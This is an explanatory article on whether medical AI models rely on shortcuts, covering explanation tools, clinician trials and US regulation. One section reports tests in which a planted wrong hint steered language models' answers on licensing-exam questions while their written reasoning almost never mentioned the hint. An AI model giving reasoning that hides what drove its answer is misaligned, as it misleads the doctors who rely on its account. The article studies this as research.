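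Nine models, most of them specialised in medicine, flipped between 3% and 37% of their answers. On the Boston X-rays, GPT-5-mini flipped 19.3% and Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 22.8%, but the researchers gave these two only the 500 hardest questions, so their rates are not comparable with the others.

Replacing a term with a synonym caused the fewest flips, at 6% to 8%. Changing "Is there X?" to wording such as "Is there any sign of X?" caused 25% to 35%. Some of those flips may be defensible, since a careful radiologist could see a faint sign of a mass but be unwilling to say there is one.

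A model can also be consistent for a bad reason. Sadanandan and Behzadan took 2,499 questions about whether a finding was present and replaced the X-rays with blank images, then with other patients' X-rays.

| | MedGemma 4B | MedGemma 27B | CheXagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that flip when reworded | 18.2% | 9.4% | 28.1% |
| Same answer with a blank image | 66.4% | 85.0% | 71.2% |
| Different answer with another patient's X-ray | 30.8% | 19.6% | 26.4% |

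The larger version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, answers more consistently than the smaller one, but its answers depend less on the X-ray. Sadanandan and Behzadan see a tension between consistency and use of the image. Three models are too few to establish that, and CheXagent doesn't fit the pattern, because it changes its answers more often than the smaller MedGemma but also depends slightly less on the image.

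Researchers examined MedGemma 4B with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal values as a few active components, to find out what changes inside the model when an answer flips. Component 3818 in layer 17 varied with how the question was framed. They selected 158 clear flips and removed this component's contribution. This recovered 45% of the gap between the "yes" and "no" scores on average and completely reversed 15% of the flips.

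Two invented cases show how the component can matter on average but reverse so few flips. If rewording moves the score gap from +2 to −1, recovering 45% of that change brings the gap back to +0.35, and the answer is "yes" again. If rewording moves the gap from +1 to −3, recovering 45% brings it only to −1.2, and the answer is still "no".

Holding the component at a fixed value while the model ran reduced flips by 31% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Because the researchers intervened on the component directly, this is evidence that the model relies on it. But most of the 158 flips remained, so other parts of the network must contribute. A hospital that can't change a model's internal values could instead rewrite every question into a standard form, which also reduced flips in the researchers' tests. This makes the answers more consistent but doesn't make them depend more on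 the X-ray.

### Planting a hint and reading the explanation

None of the explanations in these tests would show a doctor that the answer depended on the phrase "any sign of". Researchers can check more directly whether a model's stated reasons match the cause of its answer by adding a hint to the question and seeing whether the answer changes to the hinted option. If it does and the written reasoning doesn't mention the hint, they count the reasoning as unfaithful, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) explains. In early tests of this kind, which *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose an option that the researchers had favoured by reordering the answers, and their reasoning never mentioned the order.

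In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave newer models 100 written questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They added a line that gave a wrong option as the correct answer.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | 65 | 69 | 74 |
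| Mentioned the hint | almost never | 51% | almost never |

A line stating the correct answer is close to an instruction, so it is not very surprising that the models followed it. Their failure to mention it is more worrying. As the title of the 2025 paper indicates, reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, since the reasons it does give may also have influenced the answer. But the omission can still matter to a doctor. If a referral letter mentions a suspected diagnosis that is wrong, and a model adopts it but justifies it entirely from the patient's symptoms, the result would look like an independent second opinion when it only repeats the first. The sepsis alert had a similar fault when it responded to the doctor's own orders.

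Afolabi and colleagues also asked the models to support each step of their reasoning with a quotation from the question. They then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps, which they take as a sign that many stated reasons played no part. This result is weaker than it looks, because a model could use several clues and still reach the same diagnosis after losing one. For example, one question describes a baby with repeated infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, all of which point to the same rare syndrome. The researchers acknowledge that removing single steps misses such combinations.

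A trick with answer order that had worked on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 barely affected the three newer models, at least on these questions. When all the worked examples had the correct answer in position B, the models wrongly chose B in only 1% to 2% of the test questions where the answer was elsewhere. Five doctors who read the models' replies to 30 patients' questions also found very few invented facts. The doctors saw clear differences between the models, but ten laypeople rated all three about equally well, so patients may not be able to tell a good explanation from a merely readable one.

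*Position, Not Provenance* (2026) sets out a test of whether a model's written reasoning about a medical image influences its answer. The model writes its reasoning about a scan, and an editor then changes one clinical detail, such as left to right, so that the reasoning implies a different answer. If the model's answer follows the edited text, the reasoning influences the answer. This result would not show whether the reasoning came from the scan. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the descriptions that models wrote with an image and those they wrote without one.

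An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't give the cause of the model's answer, because a doctor can check its claims. If it mentions a high potassium level, the doctor can look that up in the record, but someone has to look at the X-ray again to check for a shadow in the left lung. Doctors can't check an explanation this way when it depends on a feature they can't see, such as whatever reveals sex in a retinal photograph.

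## Testing the tools that claim to show what a model used

Researchers use tools that examine the model itself to find out whether it relies on a pen mark, a scanner or the patient's age. Some calculate how the output responds to each part of the input, some alter the input, and others remove part of the model's internal values. A tool that doesn't work can still produce a plausible picture, so researchers have to test the tools. In the best tests, they either use a case where they already know the answer, such as a network with random weights, or alter the suspected feature and check whether the prediction changes.

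### Heat maps from networks that have learned nothing

Many heat maps start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one pixel changes slightly:

heat at a pixel = (change in the output) / (small change in that pixel)

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) explains the idea with a model that has only two inputs, w1·x1 + w2·x2, and whose gradient is (w1, w2). For the two skin-cancer models with weights (2, 0) and (0, 2), a gradient map would mark exactly the feature each model uses, the irregular border for one and the pen mark for the other.

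A neural network's gradient differs from image to image and describes only small changes. Suppose a network's output rises with the amount of ink in a photograph until it reaches a ceiling:

output = 2 × ink, but never more than 1

When the ink is at 1, making the mark slightly fainter does not change the output, so the gradient is zero and the map does not highlight the ink. Yet removing all the ink would lower the output from 1 to 0. Developers have invented many variants of the gradient map to avoid such problems. Grad-CAM works from a late layer of the network and produces a coarse patch. Guided backpropagation drops negative contributions as it works back to the pixels and produces what looks like a crisp drawing of the image.

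Adebayo and colleagues tested such methods by replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer, and comparing the maps before and after. A map that hardly changes can't be showing what the network learned. They also trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could learn nothing real about the categories, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that some methods, including guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM, produced maps that depended on neither the weights nor the labels. Such a map might trace the ribs and heart on any chest X-ray, and a radiologist would find it sensible even though it doesn't show what the network learned.

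*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that whether a method passes the test depends on the images. Its experiments used images that contained several objects, with one network trained to name a shape and another to name a digit. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and the maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. If an image contains only one object, maps from a trained network and a random one may both highlight it, so a method that works can still fail the test.

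### Heat maps compared with radiologists' marks

*Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) applied the randomization test to chest X-rays from a dataset with boxes marking the signs of pneumonia. Later that year, in a larger study, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency methods on two datasets, one with outlines around the abnormalities and one with boxes. All eight failed at least one criterion. Five failed the randomization test on the dataset with outlines, and two failed it on the dataset with boxes. None located abnormalities as well as networks trained for that task, which the researchers recommend if a hospital wants to know where an abnormality is.

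Saporta and colleagues tested seven methods on X-rays from Stanford in 2022 and got a similar result. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but was significantly worse than radiologists at marking disease, especially when the finding was small or had a complicated shape.

Comparing a map with a radiologist's outline tests the map and the network together. If a pneumonia network relies on the metal token in the corner of the X-ray, an accurate map marks the token and scores zero. A map that marks the right part of the lung passes, whatever property the network uses there. Arun and colleagues' repeatability criterion measures whether two networks of the same design give similar maps, and most methods did worse on it than the locating networks. But two networks of the same design can learn different features, as D'Amour and colleagues' eye networks probably did, so two different maps could both be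 correct.

The randomization test avoids these difficulties because a random network has certainly learned nothing. But passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights, and the map may still mark the wrong pixels. The test also can't help when the maps come from a different network, as the retinal heat maps did.

### Dividing a prediction among the inputs

For models with named inputs, the most popular tool gives each input a score, and the scores add up to the prediction. The scores are usually Shapley values, named after Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out a fair way to divide the winnings of a game among cooperating players. A program hides all the inputs, reveals them one at a time, and records how much the prediction changes at each step. An input's score is the average change in the prediction when that input is revealed, taken over all possible orders.

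Suppose a pneumonia model has two inputs. Its average predicted risk of death is 10% when both inputs are hidden, 20% when the program reveals only a high fever, 30% when it reveals only low blood oxygen, and 60% when it reveals both.

fever = ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 30) = 20 points

low oxygen = ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 20) = 30 points

The scores add up to 50 percentage points, the rise from 10% to 60%. Fever and low oxygen together add 20 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the method splits this extra risk equally between them.

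Hiding an input is difficult because a model can't run with a gap in its data. The program fills the gap with values from other patients, either from any patient or only from those who resemble this one in the inputs already revealed. When inputs are correlated, this choice can change the answer completely.

For example, in the training data of the two skin-cancer models, the irregular border and the pen mark always occur together. If half the patients are ill, the average score is 1 and an ill patient scores 2, which leaves a difference of one point to divide between the two features.

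| Weights | Input | Gaps filled from any patient | Gaps filled from similar patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | Border | 1 | 0.5 |
| (2, 0) | Pen mark | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 2) | Border | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 2) | Pen mark | 1 | 0.5 |

The model with weights (0, 2) uses only the pen mark. If the program reveals the border first and looks at similar patients, all of them have a pen mark, so the average score rises from 1 to 2 and the border gets the whole point. If it reveals the pen mark first, the border gets nothing. On average, the border gets half a point even though the model ignores it. The two models end up with identical credit for each input, so a developer can't use this version to tell which of them relies on the pen mark.

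Filling the gaps with values from any patient gives the right answer here, but it requires running the model on made-up patients with an irregular border and no pen mark. A weighted sum behaves predictably on such patients, but a neural network might give any output because it was never trained on patients like them. These arbitrary outputs are then included in the scores.

In the pneumonia data, asthma and wheezing would raise the same problem, as would many other overlapping inputs. The 46 inputs can also be hidden or revealed in about 70 trillion combinations, so programs generally estimate the scores from a sample of these or use a shortcut that suits one type of model. For images, the inputs are pixels or patches, and the result is another heat map.

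### What dermatologists saw in altered photographs

Counterfactual images show how a photograph would have to differ for the model to change its prediction. They can show that a whole photograph is too pink, or separate a mole's colour from its texture, which a heat map can't do. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) audits five skin-cancer classifiers with such images, which DeGrave had earlier used on the covid-19 detectors. Two of the classifiers were smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. DeepDerm reproduced a famous academic network, ModelDerm was an academic model with a later version approved for use in Europe, and the fifth copied the main design of a competition winner.

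The researchers used 20,260 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for the skin, and 889 ordinary photographs, all showing either melanomas or harmless growths that resemble melanomas. For each classifier and each collection, they trained a network to make two versions of every image, one that the classifier would classify as benign and one as malignant. Both had to stay close to the original. They also changed an existing training method to discourage alterations that didn't affect the classifier.

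Two dermatologists then independently reviewed thousands of these pairs without knowing which version was which. They picked the image they thought more likely to show a melanoma and described the differences in their own words.

The most common difference was darker pigment in the growth itself, which they noted in most pairs for every classifier. Darker pigment almost always pushed the prediction towards melanoma, as it would for a dermatologist. The exception was ModelDerm on dermatoscope images, a type that was not in its training data. The classifiers also responded to the number of colours, and some to irregular networks of pigment, which dermatologists look for too.

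The skin around the growth also affected the predictions. Brown spots and pinkness pushed them in different directions for different classifiers. Hair usually made a dermatoscope image look more benign. In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin consistently pushed predictions towards malignant, most often for the competition-style classifier, which was trained only on images of light skin. The altered images don't show whether the classifiers were responding to a dark complexion or to poor lighting. Either could cause more false alarms for dark-skinned patients, since cameras often render dark skin badly.

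DeGrave and colleagues could test the effect of pinkness directly, because colour is easy to edit without changing anything else. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's estimate of malignancy by up to 0.17 on average and raised Scanoma's, as the counterfactual images had suggested. This is good evidence that both models rely on pinkness, so lighting or a camera's colour settings can influence their results. The researchers had no reliable way to edit hair or a pigment network alone, so the evidence for those features comes only from images in which several things may have changed at once.

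How often the dermatologists noted a feature is also a poor measure of its importance, since a barely visible change might have a large effect. The method can identify only features that a person can see and describe. It would not work for features like the retinal ones that reveal a person's sex, unless the altered images exaggerated them enough for someone to notice.

Better image generators help only partly. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* reports that eye specialists could hardly tell its altered images from real ones. Realism makes an image easier to interpret, but it does not show which of the changes affected the prediction.

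Scanoma agreed with the dermatologists more than any other classifier did about which version looked malignant, but other classifiers were more accurate. A developer who chose a model because it seemed to use the same features as doctors could end up with a less accurate one.

### Components that another model can name

Counterfactual images leave the inside of the network unexplained. Sparse autoencoders, like the one that researchers used on MedGemma, try to separate the information that a network's internal values mix together. In the toy case with h1 = d + s and h2 = d − s, where d stood for fluid and s for sex (say +1 for men and −1 for women), the two values are a sum of three components:

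(h1, h2) = fluid × (1, 1) + male × (1, −1) + female × (−1, 1)

Here "male" is 1 for men and 0 for women, and "female" is the reverse. This uses more numbers than before, but each has one meaning, and every patient has at least one zero.

An autoencoder has to find such components without anyone telling it what they are. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, used one on MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports. It turns a list of internal values x into a longer list of components z, then rebuilds x from z:

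z = ReLU(W·(x − b) + c)

rebuilt x = V·z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the weights W and V and the offsets b and c. The quantity that training makes as small as possible is:

(squared difference between x and the rebuilt x) + λ × (sum of the components)

The first part makes the autoencoder keep the information. The second part penalizes every active component, so the autoencoder uses few of them, and λ sets the size of the penalty. MedSAE rewrites 512 values as 8,192 components, of which about 16 are active for a typical X-ray. It keeps 98% of the variation in the original values, though 30% of the components are never active.

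Renzulli and colleagues had MedGemma describe what the X-rays that most strongly activated a component had in common. They then gave MedGemma this description and a mixture of X-rays, half of which activated the component, and had it pick out that half. For 21 components with different descriptions, MedGemma was right at least 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only two of MedCLIP's original values reached 70%.

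That comparison favors the autoencoder if the researchers tested all its components, because there are 16 times as many components as original values, and testing more candidates produces more successes. Their other evidence is better. High scores were more common among the autoencoder's components overall, and the scores fell when the researchers shuffled the descriptions.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026), a team mostly at Stanford applied sparse autoencoders to 909,873 CT and MRI slices. They trained the autoencoders on the internal values of BiomedParse, a model built for medical images, and DINOv3, built for images in general. Using ten components, they kept up to 87.8% of BiomedParse's performance.

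The percentage overstates how much performance the ten components kept, because guessing alone would keep 55%. BiomedParse's AUC fell from 0.907 to about 0.80, so the components kept about 73% of its advantage over guessing. The tasks were about anatomy, such as which organs a slice contains, and none of the scans came from diseased patients. The result shows that a few components can describe much of normal anatomy, which is useful for searching an archive, but it does not show that ten would be enough for a diagnosis.

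As a control, Wesp and colleagues trained autoencoders on a version of BiomedParse with random weights. Some of these rebuilt the internal values almost as accurately as those trained on the real model, but the AUC on the anatomical tasks was only 0.61 to 0.65. An autoencoder can thus accurately rebuild internal values that contain very little useful information.

The researchers tested the names by showing a second copy of MedGemma the same images as the first and having it choose the right description from five. It chose correctly for 83 of DINOv3's 100 components and 70 of BiomedParse's, where chance would give 20. The test used the 100 components from each model that had scored best for having a single meaning, and the four wrong descriptions came from other components, so many were probably easy to rule out. No doctor checked the names. When the researchers searched for abdominal CT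 scans of an elderly patient, BiomedParse's components led to chest images, while DINOv3's led to abdominal images but did not capture the patient's age.

If a name passes such a test, the images that activate the component share something the name describes, but they may share other things too. MedGemma's name for one MedSAE component describes "severe right-sided pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung), air under the skin and "multiple lines/tubes in place". The component might respond to the collapsed lung, the tubes, or both. As with the chest-tube shortcut, the difference matters most for patients who haven't been treated yet. To find out, researchers would need X-rays of collapsed lungs without tubes and of tubes without collapsed lungs.

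Naming a component does not show that a diagnosis depends on it. Showing that requires intervening on the component, as researchers did with component 3818 in MedGemma.

Doctors can at least reject some names. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, showed 19 components from RETFound, the retinal foundation model, to an ophthalmologist who did not see the diagnoses and judged 13 of them clinically meaningful. One of the rejected components predicted short-sightedness well but responded to the edge of the picture. Seven of the 20 components that best predicted glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, were also among the 20 that best predicted whether a patient was 60 or older, compared with less than one expected by chance. Even a sparse component can therefore mix a disease with age, and Sharma used erasure to investigate why.

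### Erasing age and sex

Erasure removes one kind of information from a model's internal values. In Sharma's version, the program subtracts the women's average values from the men's and treats the result as the direction for sex. It then removes that direction from every patient's values. In the toy case, the averages differ by (2, −2), and removing this direction replaces both h1 and h2 with their mean, d, which keeps the information about fluid but not about sex. The same method removes age, using the difference between the averages for people over and under 60.

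A simple disease classifier then learns from the remaining values, and the cost of erasure is:

cost = AUC after erasure − AUC before erasure

Sharma found a negative cost, meaning that the erased information helped, in all 12 settings tested. These covered three models for detecting glaucoma in two collections of retinal photographs, ODIR-5K and PAPILA, and three others for detecting an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs in X-rays from the NIH.

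There are two possible reasons for this. The classifier may use age as a shortcut and rate older-looking eyes as diseased because the patients in the data are older than the healthy people. Or the disease may resemble ageing. Glaucoma and age both change the optic disc, so removing signs of age could also remove signs of glaucoma, even if the classifier never used age to predict disease. Sharma calls this an overlap.

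To separate the two, Sharma paired each diseased patient with a healthy one of the same sex whose age differed by at most two years. Within these pairs, age and sex say almost nothing about who is ill, so a shortcut through them stops working, while an overlap would remain. The classifier trains again on the pairs alone, before and after erasure. Removing any two directions can cost a little accuracy, so Sharma also shuffled age and sex among the patients, erased the meaningless directions that resulted, and subtracted their average cost:

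excess cost = cost in matched pairs − average cost in the same pairs with age and sex shuffled

The table gives averages over 20 different ways of pairing the patients. Each range covers three models.

| Disease and images | Cost, all patients | Excess, matched on age | Excess, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | −0.022 to −0.008 | −0.008 to +0.001 | within 0.001 of zero |
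| Glaucoma, PAPILA | −0.090 to −0.032 | +0.003 to +0.017 | not tested |
| Enlarged heart, NIH | −0.026 to −0.016 | −0.008 to −0.002 | within 0.001 of zero |
| Fluid around the lungs, NIH | −0.022 to −0.013 | within 0.001 of zero | within 0.001 of zero |

After matching, the erasure did not measurably reduce any model's accuracy, which points to a shortcut. Matching on age alone left a small loss for enlarged heart that could have been mistaken for shared biology, but it disappeared once the pairs were also matched on sex. PAPILA had only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex as well.

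The same data give another reason not to infer that a model relies on information because it encodes it. On PAPILA, the general-purpose model DINOv2 encoded much less about age than RETFound did, but erasure lowered its performance more (by 0.090, against 0.057 for RETFound).

Sharma tried the test on cases with a known answer, which show its limits better than the main results do. To imitate an overlap between disease and age, Sharma shifted the internal values of diseased patients in the direction that represents age. In ODIR-5K, a small shift moved the change in RETFound's performance after erasure from −0.022 to −0.081, but the excess after matching was only −0.004. Doubling the shift brought the excess to −0.007. The classifier had rebuilt most of the erased signal from other values that correlate with it.

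Sharma treats anything smaller than 0.005 as undetectable because a planted age shortcut in DINOv2 sometimes produced a false overlap of up to that size. The test would therefore have missed the smaller planted overlap in RETFound, even though that overlap nearly quadrupled the original effect. This means the results for retinal photographs are compatible with a fair amount of shared biology. The chest X-ray results are stronger, because the same small shift produced an excess of −0.010 there, while the real excess for that model was −0.0002.

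Age can be both a shortcut and a legitimate predictor of glaucoma. PAPILA's healthy volunteers are younger than its patients because of how the researchers recruited them, so a model that relies on that gap will do worse elsewhere. But glaucoma does become more common with age, and heart-risk calculators use age openly for the same reason. The model's score can mislead a doctor who takes it as a sign of damage in the eye. Among healthy people in PAPILA, the ten eyes with the highest glaucoma scores belonged to people 15 years older than the ten with the lowest, and an ophthalmologist saw no clear difference between the two groups' optic discs.

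Further training on a small dataset can strengthen the correlation between a model's glaucoma score and age without changing the AUC, the usual measure of accuracy. When Sharma retrained part of RETFound on PAPILA, the AUC stayed at about 0.83, but the correlation in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. On the larger ODIR-5K, retraining raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.91 and the correlation only from 0.11 to 0.15.

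Erasure is more useful as a test than as a remedy. After Sharma removed age from RETFound's values for ODIR-5K, a simple weighted sum could no longer detect it, but a small neural network still could, almost as well as before (AUC 0.721, down from 0.722). A developer who built a neural network on the "erased" values could therefore bring the shortcut back. Matching on age and sex also does not control for differences between scanners or hospitals.

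### Whether explanations help clinicians catch a biased model

Auditors have the model, thousands of images and plenty of time, while a clinician usually has one patient and, at best, a heat map. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians can recognise a biased model with so little information. The study recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the predictions they saw came from a standard model and others from one that the researchers had deliberately biased.

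| What the clinicians saw | Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard prediction | +2.9 points |
| Standard prediction and explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased prediction | −11.3 points |
| Biased prediction and explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered 2.3 of the lost points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A moderate benefit is possible, but even at the top of the interval, clinicians would have done better without the biased model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the fault was visible in the explanations, which highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80.

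This fits the warning by Ghassemi and colleagues that explanations of single predictions offer false hope. A highlighted patch of bone on one X-ray may look odd to a clinician, but it doesn't show that the model treats all old patients alike. An auditor can detect that pattern by comparing error rates by age.

Explanations may be more useful for persuading doctors to accept good advice. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 125 radiologists, other doctors and trainees looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. In separate sessions, they read every scan once without AI, once with an AI prediction, and once with a prediction plus marks on the scan. Rejecting correct advice did more harm than following wrong advice, and the marks made participants less likely to reject correct advice.

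Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reported in October on the trial's publication in The Lancet Digital Health. With correct, annotated advice, the odds of a right diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI (confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). This figure excludes cases with wrong advice and compares annotated advice with no AI, so it does not measure what the annotations add. The advice was correct in 80% of cases, so participants had four times as many chances to reject good advice as to follow bad advice. With a less accurate model, following its advice too readily could become the bigger problem.

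The marks in this trial are also an easier kind of explanation to check, because a doctor can look at the marked spot and see whether there is blood. But checking takes time, and correct annotated advice did not significantly reduce reading time.

Other studies that compare explanations with a prediction alone have had mixed results. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found that 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate when they got an explanation with the prediction, regardless of their experience. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons that it rates as relatively reliable. Predictions raised the neurosurgeons' accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heat maps brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. Averages can also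 hide differences between clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested a network that estimates the stage of a pregnancy by comparing images with prototypes, much like the networks that Rudin proposes. Some clinicians did worse with its explanations than without them.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared several kinds of explanation. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs each, with help from a model that was right about ten of them. The written explanations came from GPT-4V, which was given the model's prediction and had to justify it, so they were not evidence of how the model had reached that prediction.

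| Shown with the prediction | Change in accuracy when the model was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Explanations that helped more when the model was right also hurt more when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same for less accurate models, written explanations would beat a prediction alone whenever the model was right more than about 58% of the time. They helped on average here because the model was accurate, not because people could tell its correct answers from its wrong ones.

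Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph. The doctors' accuracy rose by 25.8 points with a bare prediction and by 17.7 with a written explanation, though the difference was not significant. Wrong predictions hardly affected them, but their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time without help, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could change. The result is therefore weak evidence that clinicians catch the model's mistakes, which is how Zewe presents it in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT article on the version published in Nature Medicine. Medical students relied on the model more than the doctors did in the same task, which is a better sign that expertise protects people.

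*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a language model to explain its suggestions to radiologists. The study found that radiologists made the most accurate diagnoses when the model gave step-by-step reasoning. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it gave a list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well.

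Whether doctors see a model's prediction before or after making their own diagnosis can also affect how much their accuracy depends on the model's. In Xu and colleagues' study, some doctors saw the prediction first and others diagnosed first. When the prediction came with a written explanation, the share of doctors who were right only when the model was right was 19 percentage points higher among those who saw the prediction first. The two groups' final accuracy was about the same, so asking doctors to diagnose first would sacrifice little accuracy, and it would leave a record of what they thought before the model could influence them.

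## What the law asks developers to know and disclose

In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did little to help clinicians notice a biased model. US and EU law still treat explanation as a safeguard, but no rule in either place clearly requires developers to find out which features a medical model relies on. The rules mostly require evidence of how well the model performs and on which patients, plus some account of its inputs and training data. One US rule goes further and lets software skip device review if a doctor can check the basis of its advice.

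### FDA review of AI-enabled devices

Software that diagnoses disease from a scan is a medical device in the United States, and its maker must generally satisfy the FDA before selling it. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on what developers should submit for devices that contain AI. The 67-page draft covers a product's whole life cycle, according to Al-Faruque's *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (2025). The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI as health care*, reads it as asking developers to describe the model's architecture, test it on representative populations, address bias early and watch for falling performance after launch.

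The architecture is the only disclosure about the inside of the model, and it does not list the features the model uses. A developer can state the exact number of layers and weights without knowing whether the network uses the lungs or a metal token in the corner of the X-ray. The FDA likewise based its authorisation of Artera's prostate test on validation and subgroup results.

FDA guidance describes the agency's current thinking and does not bind developers. An FDA agenda lists the final version of this guidance on its B-list, which is for topics the agency finishes as resources permit.

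### Whether a doctor can review the basis of a recommendation

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of the FDA's hands. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, interprets the four criteria that such software has to meet:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as an electrocardiogram or a genetic sequence.
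2. It works with medical information of the kind doctors discuss with each other or with patients, such as symptoms and test results.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on it.

Models that analyse retinal photographs, X-rays, tumour slides or electrocardiograms fail the first criterion, so they remain devices no matter how well they can be explained. The fourth criterion matters mainly for models that use records or written findings, such as the pneumonia model with its 46 named inputs.

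For software to meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended patients and the inputs. It should also describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm, and give enough detail about the data for doctors to judge whether their own patients resemble those in it. The output should include notice of any missing or unexpected values.

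It is unclear whether the FDA's guidance requires developers to name the features a model relies on. The FDA wants inputs whose meaning a doctor can understand, and writes that it will help doctors to see how the logic applied to the particular patient. But the developer's summary of the general approach can be as broad as "statistical modeling" or "AI/ML techniques". A neural network with named inputs might therefore pass even if nobody knows how it combines them. A stricter reader could object that doctors can't review the basis for a recommendation if nobody can state it.

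The FDA is firmer about time-critical software, which fails the fourth criterion. A doctor facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review anything, and is more prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. The FDA illustrates its limits with pairs of similar products, and would not regulate those on the left if they meet the other requirements.

| Left alone | Regulated as a device |
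|---|---|
| Predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart event in the next 24 hours |
| Drafts a summary and suggested diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Analyses the image to produce the findings |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide urgent care |
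| Suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values | Makes a definitive diagnosis from images or waveforms |

A sepsis alert seems to belong on the right, since hours matter. However, the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still has not said when a decision counts as time-critical.

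The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", in the words of its commissioner, Marty Makary. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual that the agency made such changes without first asking for public comment.

Under the exemption, a developer can explain the basis for its software's recommendations instead of showing the FDA that the software performs well. The developer should still describe how the software was validated, but the FDA does not review the results before the software goes on sale. That would be fair if doctors could reliably spot a bad model from the explanation. A doctor would probably object to the pneumonia model's asthma rule, but not to the sepsis model's weight on antibiotic orders.

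### Source attributes in health-record software

A second American rule, HTI-1, covered many tools whether or not the FDA reviewed them. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a voluntary certification programme for electronic record software. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, HTI-1 has required any certified product that includes a predictive tool to give users a list of 31 "source attributes", also called a model card, according to Nonalgorithmic's critical blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

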